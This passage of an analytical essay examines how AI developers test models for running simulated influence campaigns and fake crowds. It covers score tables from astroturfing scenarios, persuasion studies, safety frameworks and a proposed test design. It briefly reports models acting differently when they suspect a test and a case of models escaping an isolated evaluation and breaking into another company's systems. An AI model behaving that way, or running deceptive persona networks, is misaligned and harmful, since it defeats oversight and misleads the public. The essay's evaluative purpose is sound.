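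The test has two scenarios. In the voter suppression scenario, the model receives instructions to run an astroturfing campaign to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. In the domestic polarization scenario, it has to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages adapted to each group's culture.

In the original version, Anthropic ran each scenario three times at each of three levels of platform resistance, for a total of nine runs per scenario. It scored each run against 70 success criteria and reported the average share the model met. Mythos Preview's 59.5% on voter suppression means it met about 42 of the 70 criteria in an average run.

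| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 67.1% | 46.8% |

Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 in both scenarios, but Anthropic judged that it could not manage personas and a network of accounts on its own. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 would all need substantial human direction for many steps in a campaign.

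A more capable model does not always run a better influence campaign. Anthropic described Mythos 5 in June 2026 as the most capable model it had trained, yet it scored 6 to 8 points below Opus 4.8. In the voter suppression scenario, its accounts' activity patterns made them easier to detect. In the other scenario, it struggled to keep its accounts coordinated after the simulated platforms had flagged them as inauthentic.

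These were failures of the crowd as a whole, which a test of individual posts would have missed. The overall score gives only a rough idea of how serious they were, because it averages 70 criteria and success at one task can make up for failure at another. A real campaign with excellent posts could still end if a platform removed all its accounts. Anthropic also published no margins of error for these scores, so a gap of a few points between two models could be due to chance in the nine runs.

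### The redesigned test

Anthropic changed the evaluation substantially for Opus 5 in July 2026. The model now had to obtain a phone number and an email address to create an account. It could read replies to its posts, and the simulated operator could change the campaign's objective partway through. The difficulty levels had previously differed in how much the platforms resisted the campaign, but now differed in the number of personas, the choice of platforms and the length of the campaign.

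Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each difficulty level, scored the runs with a new 32-point rubric, and reported the median score for the highest level only. It kept the same scenarios and ran some older models through the new test.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression, out of 32 | Domestic polarization, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
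| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

These scores cannot be compared with the old ones, even as percentages. Mythos 5 met 46.8% of the old criteria for domestic polarization and earned 73% of the new points. The model had not improved between the two tests, so the whole increase came from the redesign.

The redesign also changed how the models compared. Opus 4.8 beat Mythos 5 in both scenarios on the old test, but on the new one it was three points behind on voter suppression and only half a point ahead on polarization. Every model scored lower on polarization than on voter suppression on the old test, whereas three of the first four models scored higher on polarization on the new one. The new test may be more realistic, as Anthropic intended, but these reversals suggest that a model's score depends heavily on what the designers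 choose to simulate and reward.

Another limitation of the median is that it describes a typical attempt, while someone running real campaigns could make many attempts and continue only with those that worked. The best of the eight runs would therefore also be informative. The worst would be too, because a model that sometimes gets all its accounts banned needs closer supervision than one that never does.

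### Scores near the maximum

Anthropic judged that Opus 5 remained well below the ability needed to run an operation by itself. Mythos 5.1, whose system card came out less than six weeks later, scored within 2.5 points of the maximum on voter suppression and within 3.5 points on polarization. Anthropic associates scores in that range with the higher of its two risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which involves running deceptive operations from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight.

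Anthropic nevertheless classified the result as inconclusive, for two reasons. First, the test appeared to be saturated, with models scoring so close to the maximum that it could no longer clearly distinguish levels of ability near the threshold. Second, the higher tier also requires abilities such as building relationships, exploiting trust and changing beliefs over a long period, which the test could not establish because its targets were simulated users played by Claude.

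The second reason is stronger than the first. A saturated test can't show how far a model exceeds the required level, but if the test measured the right things, a score near the maximum would still be good evidence that the model had reached that level.

Using Claude to play the audience could bias the result in either direction. Simulated users might find arguments convincing because a similar model wrote them, or overlook stylistic habits that would annoy a person. Or they might be more suspicious than real readers, who usually give a comment a few seconds of attention. Simulated users may also be too similar to one another, as the innocent channels in the simulated Telegram were.

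The test's moderation is equally hard to compare with moderation on real platforms. Anthropic based the bans and rate limits on how platforms behave, but platforms also have private information about each account, and Reddit's filters hid most of the accounts in the Zurich experiment. A high score against simulated moderators is therefore weak evidence that a model's accounts would last on a real platform.

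The system cards also don't establish how much uplift the models provide, which is how much more an actor achieves with the model than with existing tools. Measuring uplift would require a comparison, for example between teams running the same simulated campaign with and without the model. Anthropic reports no score for human operators, so it is unclear whether a competent marketing firm would score above or below 29.5 points.

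Anthropic said in the Mythos 5.1 card that it was developing a more realistic evaluation. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on malicious influence campaigns in their system card. If that section uses the same 32-point rubric, the new model's scores could exceed those of Mythos 5.1 by at most 2.5 and 3.5 points, however much more capable it is.

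A model may also behave differently if it realises that a campaign is simulated. In Anthropic's general audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, which is separate from the influence test, investigators used tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it chose to do. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little indication of the effect's size or direction. In a mock campaign, a model might hold back because it suspects someone is checking for dangerous abilities, or go further because it believes nobody will be harmed.

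### What the test measures about voices

The new test's difficulty depends partly on the number of personas, so a model that scores well at the highest level has presumably sustained a fairly large operation. This makes the test more relevant to simulated crowds than one in which a model writes a single post. But a model could run many accounts without giving each a distinct and consistent voice.

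Anthropic's Mythos 5 card gives two examples of the original criteria: whether accounts posted at realistic times for their stated locations, and whether the model adjusted its content in response to engagement data. The first is a narrow test of consistency, because an account's activity has to fit only one fact in its biography. The second concerns the campaign's effectiveness. None of the criteria described in the cards for Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 measures whether the personas write differently from each other, hold a realistic range of opinions or remember what they said the week before.

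The rubrics may include such criteria without the cards mentioning them. Even then, a total score would not reveal how well a model had met them. Suppose a model runs 50 accounts that post at sensible times and recover from bans, but all make much the same argument. If the average correlation between their messages is 0.2, the formula for the effective number of voices gives

$$\frac{50}{1 + 49 \times 0.2} \approx 4.6$$

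The model could earn most of the points for running the campaign while producing fewer than five independent voices.

Anthropic could fill much of this gap without designing another simulation, provided that it kept the posts from its existing runs. It could test how often a classifier matched each post to the right persona, or check whether the accounts resemble one another more than real people discussing the same subject do. It could also ask each persona about its biography at the start and end of a campaign. Reporting these results separately would show whether the helpful-only models have become better at simulating distinct people or only at managing many accounts.

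### Tests of persuasion and manipulation

Other published tests mostly measure whether a model can change what someone believes or does. Any such influence is persuasion, and manipulation is persuasion by unfair means, such as exploiting a person's fears. In Google DeepMind's 2026 studies of harmful manipulation, more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain and India talked with a model about public policy, finance or health. The researchers recorded how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. The two were not consistently related, so counting manipulative messages is a poor substitute for measuring their effects.

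Real participants are a clear advantage over Anthropic's simulated audience. But each participant had one conversation with one model, and the model did not have to pass as several people or maintain an identity for weeks.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, built a test of whether a model tries to persuade, rather than whether it succeeds. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) asked one model to persuade a second, which played a person, while a third judged whether the first had tried. The topics ranged from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. Many models argued for harmful positions, and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safety training) could make them more likely to do so.

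FAR.AI's test measures whether a model tries to persuade people or refuses, not how persuasive it is. A highly persuasive model would score zero if it always refused, and a helpful-only model might try in every conversation without convincing anyone. The result complements a campaign test run on a helpful-only model but can't replace it.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory in China, tested models for several kinds of risk. Its persuasion test, like those above, measured whether one model could shift the opinions of one listener, either a person or another model. It placed most of the tested models in its middle "yellow" zone for persuasion because they influenced people effectively.

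OpenAI's published persuasion tests have the same structure. In one, models wrote replies to posts from a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView, and human raters compared their persuasiveness with that of users' replies. In another, a model posing as a con artist tried to get money from a second model. The con artist had to maintain only one false identity for a single conversation.

Government institutes have concentrated on other questions. The UK AI Security Institute contributed to Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5 and Opus 5, but the sections on its work cover cybersecurity and the models' alignment and monitoring. The institute also took part in a persuasion experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models, again in separate conversations between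 one person and one model. Of all these tests, only Anthropic's requires a model to operate a network of personas.

### Why persuasion scores can't replace a crowd test

A persuasion experiment usually compares people who talked with the model to a control group who did not. If $\bar{Y}$ is a group's average agreement with some statement afterwards, the effect is

$$\Delta = \bar{Y}_{\text{model}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

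Suppose 500 people talk with a model and their average agreement afterward is 58 out of 100, compared with 50 in the control group. The effect is 8 points. It would be the same whether the model adopted a different persona for each participant or gave all 500 almost identical arguments, because participants never see each other's conversations and the formula doesn't compare the conversations. If they appeared together in a public forum, the repetition in the second case would be obvious.

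A crowd can also influence people when none of its messages is persuasive. Someone who reads 200 comments against a housing plan may conclude that the neighbourhood opposes it, even if every argument is weak. If the comments are fake, they mislead the reader about what other people think, so ordinary comments that nobody finds suspicious may work better than eloquent ones.

Persuasiveness may even conflict with the ability to simulate a convincing crowd. Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, and that models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with facts and figures. A thread in which a hundred people all wrote this way would not be believable, even though a single such commenter would be. Training a model to make every message as persuasive as possible might therefore reduce the variety that a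 convincing crowd needs.

Persuasion scores still matter for some campaigns. The seven invented Iranian journalists needed articles that editors would accept and readers would take seriously, and an account that spends months befriending its target depends heavily on one-to-one influence. But persuasion tests don't measure whether a model can write as many distinct people. A model could pass all of them and still give 500 commenters the same voice. Some campaigns also don't need persuasive writing, so a model that none of these tests would flag could still fill a public consultation with comments from different, forgettable, fictional residents.

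## Whether crowd simulation should count as a dangerous capability

Leading AI developers publish policies that list the abilities they consider most dangerous. They test new models for these abilities, and strengthen safeguards or delay a release when a model crosses a threshold. Neither OpenAI nor Google lists crowd simulation by name. The nearest category is persuasion, or harmful manipulation, and developers differ widely in how they treat it.

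### Current rules

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. According to Fortune (2025), the company had said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk", so high persuasiveness alone could have blocked a model's release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced those four categories with three: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company now handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Persuasion is also not one of the "research categories", which cover risks that OpenAI is still learning to measure. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports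 that a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI dropping persuasion from its 2025 framework, and criticised defending only against threats that somebody can describe in detail. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to revise the framework but did not mention persuasion. OpenAI was still applying the 2025 framework two weeks later, in September 2026, when it published *Path to Astra*.

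European rules give manipulation more weight. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU AI Act, includes harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the requirements of the code and a Californian law, defines this risk to include influence operations and "other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion". That describes a simulated crowd much better than "persuasion" does. But the framework sets three capability tiers for each of its other risks and none for manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release.

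Unlike a test before release, monitoring can show who is asking for 50 casual comments and what else they have asked for. But it begins only after release, and it can't cover a model that people run on their own computers. The monitoring team could also use the results of an earlier test to decide what size of campaign to look for.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets an exploratory threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of interactions with the model, to an extent that could cause severe harm. This fits a model that persuades people in conversation, but it fits a simulated crowd poorly because readers may scroll past without replying to anyone. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses that model against the threshold and includes external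 testing, but it has sections on testing misuse safeguards only for cybersecurity and weapons.

Anthropic's higher tier for harmful manipulation comes closest to covering a simulated crowd, since it concerns running a whole deceptive operation with less than 10% human oversight. But the tier depends on how much the model does alone, not on how many people it can convincingly imitate. It would not apply if an operator did a fifth of the work and used the model to produce 500 distinct voices.

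### Faking a consensus

People often judge what others think by counting voices. In a January 2026 *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues argue that swarms of AI agents could exploit this habit. They define a swarm as a set of agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to reactions as they happen, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. One operator could use a swarm to make a view look popular in several communities at once, including ones that usually disagree.

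The number of comments can change what a reader should believe even if none of them contains a good argument. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 50% chance that most of the town supports a plan, and each comment in favour is 1.2 times as likely to appear if most people do. Twenty independent comments multiply the odds by $1.2^{20} \approx 38$, so the resident should be about 97% sure of majority support. If one operator wrote all 20, they provide no more evidence than a single comment, which would justify 55% confidence. The resident's reasoning is sound except for the assumption that 20 people wrote the comments.

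A swarm could also drive a politician or journalist out of public life with abuse that seems to come from thousands of strangers, which doesn't require persuading anyone either.

The article is mainly an argument about what could happen. Schroeder and colleagues describe these harms as conditional, and mention trends that might limit them, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets. They also want leading developers to submit models to standardised "stress-tests", but these would miss part of the problem because they would test persuasion rather than the ability to simulate crowds.

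*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a more useful standard than persuasiveness. Under this standard, a capability is dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The danger becomes significant when more people can cause the harm, or when the harm becomes substantially faster, larger, more reliable or easier to conceal. For a fake consensus, the constraint is the work of recruiting many different people or imitating them by hand. The objections to counting crowd simulation as dangerous are mostly about how much that constraint matters.

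### Reaching an audience

CSIS uses propaganda as an example of a problem that AI only partly solves, because an operator with unlimited text still needs people to read it. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of the 2016 Russian operation on Twitter, which found that only 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content and found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Most of the fake accounts in more recent takedowns also had little engagement.

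The objection is much weaker where the venue already has an audience. Federal agencies have to consider the comments they receive, and survey companies collect every answer. The AI accounts in the Zurich experiment did not need to win followers, because they replied to people who had asked for arguments. A crowd simulator could therefore do harm in a public consultation even if it would fail on social media.

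On social media, the danger depends mainly on whether models can build an audience for themselves. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to map social networks to find receptive communities, try many versions of a message and stay active for long periods. If they are right, building an audience will become easier as models improve. Researchers could test this prediction.

### The price of existing fakes

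Fraudsters produced fake support on a huge scale without language models. In its 2017 campaign against net neutrality, the broadband industry paid about 50 cents for each fake comment. According to Schroeder and colleagues, private sellers already offer everything from inflated follower counts to complete influence operations at remarkably low prices. If uplift means how many more messages an operator can afford, a new model may provide hardly any uplift.

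But those comments were cheap partly because they were so alike, which also helped researchers recognise many of them. A model might produce more varied comments for the same money. Uplift should therefore be measured by how many more distinct voices a model lets someone create without being detected. Nobody knows how large that number is for current models. Simulated survey answers vary less than real people's, which suggests that it is smaller than the models' fluent individual posts would imply.

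### Open-weight models

Restraint by one developer achieves little if an operator can download a similar model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier on common benchmarks and notes that people can remove safeguards from these models fairly easily.

Before releasing a model that has reached a threshold, Google considers whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. It also warns that some protections work only if the whole industry adopts them. Comparing a model with those already public makes sense for a single release, but if every developer does this, each can point to the others and no release ever counts as raising the risk.

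Testing is still worthwhile even though open-weight models give reason to doubt that refusals will stop determined operators. If the estimated lag of 3 to 12 months also holds for crowd simulation, testing a leading closed model would give platforms and agencies that much notice of what anyone will be able to run privately. Developers of open-weight models have even more reason to test, because they can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Casper and Mindermann recommend checking for the worst misuse before release, including what happens when somebody deliberately retrains the model for harm.

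### Honest uses

The same ability lets researchers pilot a questionnaire or fill gaps in a survey. Schroeder and colleagues also see civic uses, such as tools that help people take part when they lack time or language skills, provided the tools disclose their use of AI and don't impersonate anyone. Defenders need simulated crowds to test their detectors.

A developer can still treat the ability as dangerous without making the model refuse. Cybersecurity is a good precedent because the same skills help attackers and defenders find flaws, and CSIS recommends structured access to highly capable models together with secure access for defenders. For crowds, the natural place for a restriction is the step from writing text to operating accounts. A developer could let anyone use the model to write survey answers for 50 personas, but require more information before letting it run 50 accounts on a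 live platform. Someone could still post the text by hand, but they would save much less labour.

### How high to set the bar

It would be hard to show that crowd simulation meets all five of OpenAI's current criteria. Harm is plausible, and a better test could make the ability measurable, but whether the risk is new depends on how much uplift AI provides, which is unknown. Severity is harder to establish. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident as examples of severe harm, and neither is a natural measure of a corrupted consultation. An agency can also reopen a consultation after discovering fraud, although rerunning an election is much harder. Google gives similar reasons for not requiring more expensive security for manipulative models, namely that the harm develops more slowly and society has ways to defend itself.

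On this evidence, crowd simulation doesn't belong in the same class as help with biological weapons, but it merits regular testing and its own, lower threshold. Google's "tracked capability levels" would be a suitable category, since they cover risks that are significant but may not be severe. Google uses these levels for weapons and for AI research and misalignment, and says it may add others.

### What a sound test would need

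Every contestant might get the same crowd size, budget and deadline, such as 200 identities, $1,000 and four weeks. Without such limits, a high score could reflect spending rather than ability. For example, the Zurich team's software wrote 16 drafts of each comment and selected one, which a researcher then reviewed. Human work should count towards the budget, and testers should report how many hours it took.

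The test should use a helpful-only model, so that refusals don't hide its ability, and give it repeated attempts. OpenAI treats a single attempt to measure a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users might achieve, so the best run matters as well as the typical one.

A test of how the personas interact over time needs to run for weeks in a closed environment, so that they have time to contradict themselves, lose their memories or grow alike. They also need people to talk to, because an audience of AI agents may be too uniform and recorded users can't reply. Paid participants could use a private forum after agreeing to join a study where some accounts may be artificial. That warning would probably make them more suspicious than ordinary readers, so the results could understate how well the crowd would do elsewhere.

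The test forum must have no route to real platforms or agencies. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An influence test would give a model many identities and instructions to deceive, so a similar escape could expose the public to the influence campaign.

Google DeepMind (2026) measures participants' attitudes before and after they talk with a model, and a crowd test could do the same. Participants should also estimate what share of the forum holds each view. A change in those estimates would be a direct measure of fake consensus, even if nobody's own opinion changed.

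**Separate scores for the four properties.** Consistency and difference between voices need a score that penalises both too little and too much. If $s$ is the simulated figure and $h$ is the figure for real people, one option is

$$100 \times \min\left(\frac{s}{h}, \frac{h}{s}\right)$$

To score the difference between voices, testers should apply the formula separately to variation within personas and variation between them, then keep the lower score, because errors in the two can offset each other in the total. In the European data from Suchecki and Florès, the total variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers was 87% of the human level, which would earn a score of 87. Scored separately, variation within personas earns 32 and variation between them earns 31, because one was far too small and the other far too large.

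Match to a real population could be scored as 100 minus the total variation distance, in percentage points, between the simulated crowd's answers and those in an unpublished survey that the model can't have seen in training. Resistance to detection could be scored as the percentage of accounts still active at the end.

A developer who knows the detectors can train a model to pass them. In the survey experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one designer's agent escaped every check after practising on those checks. An outside body could keep the detectors secret and replace some of them for each test. It should set them to flag no more than, say, 1% of genuine accounts, including those of people who openly campaign together. Otherwise, a detector could look effective by flagging anyone who agrees with their neighbours.

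**Comparison with the alternatives.** Testers should give the new model, a human team, a template bot and the best open-weight model the same task and budget. Suppose the effective number of voices among the surviving accounts averages 18 for the human team, 2 for the template bot, 24 for the open-weight model and 30 for the new model. The new model then provides 12 more voices than the human team, but only 6 more than the open-weight model, which an operator could already download for free.

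Both comparisons matter under Google's rules. Its threshold concerns harm beyond what would happen without generative AI, but Google can also consider other public models when deciding whether to release its own. So the new model in this example might cross the threshold, and Google might still judge that it adds little risk.

Chance complicates the smaller comparison. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 8 voices and each contestant has 10 runs, the 95% margin of error for a difference is

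$$1.96 \times 8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{10}} \approx 7$$

The lead of 12 exceeds this margin, but the lead of 6 does not. Forty runs each would reduce the margin to about 3.5. Adding more accounts to a run wouldn't have the same effect, because accounts that share a model also share its mistakes.

### An illustrative scorecard

The scores below are invented. They use the measures above, with 100 as the best possible result.

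| Property | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency within a voice | 96 | 74 |
| Match to a real population | 92 | 60 |
| Difference between voices | 88 | 70 |
| Resistance to detection | 24 | 72 |
| **Average** | **75** | **69** |

The detectors removed 76% of Model A's accounts but missed most of Model B's, so Model B may be the more dangerous of the two despite its lower average score. Its crowd is less lifelike in every other respect, but its poor match to the population would matter little to someone using it to deceive people.

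A better summary would be each model's lowest score among the properties a given use requires. Deception over several weeks requires consistency, difference and resistance to detection, so Model A gets 24 and Model B gets 70. Survey research requires consistency, match and difference, so Model A gets 88 and Model B gets 60. Model A is therefore better for research and Model B for deception, which a single average would not show.

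A model's lowest score can understate the danger it poses. A one-off comment to an agency requires almost no memory, so a model that fails on consistency could still flood a consultation. A person might also be able to make up for a model's weakness. If an hour of human help a day raised Model A's resistance to detection from 24 to 70, its low score without help would be little reassurance, so the test should include some runs with human help.

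### What to publish and what to withhold

CSIS recommends that developers disclose enough about their methods and limitations for others to audit them, without publishing instructions that would enable misuse. For a crowd test, the public report should include all four scores, their margins of error, the budget, the number of runs, the human hours and the comparison groups' results. It should also give the detectors' false-positive rate, because the survival rate is hard to interpret without it.

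Developers should withhold the prompts, the software that ran the accounts and the methods that helped them evade detection. The detectors' identity should stay secret too, or the next model's developer could prepare for them.

Failures are harder to report safely, because an operator could use a precise account of how detectors caught a crowd to fix its flaws. A developer can publish the general type of failure, such as accounts becoming too similar after two weeks, and share the exact signals privately with platforms. Detection researchers could apply for access to the posts under conditions that prevent them from sharing them.

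This secrecy could let a developer hide embarrassing results by calling them dangerous. To limit that risk, the developer should announce the measures and thresholds before the test, and independent auditors should see every run, including those the developer considers faulty. If the developer leaves a run out of the published scores, the report should give the reason, and the auditors should say whether they agree.
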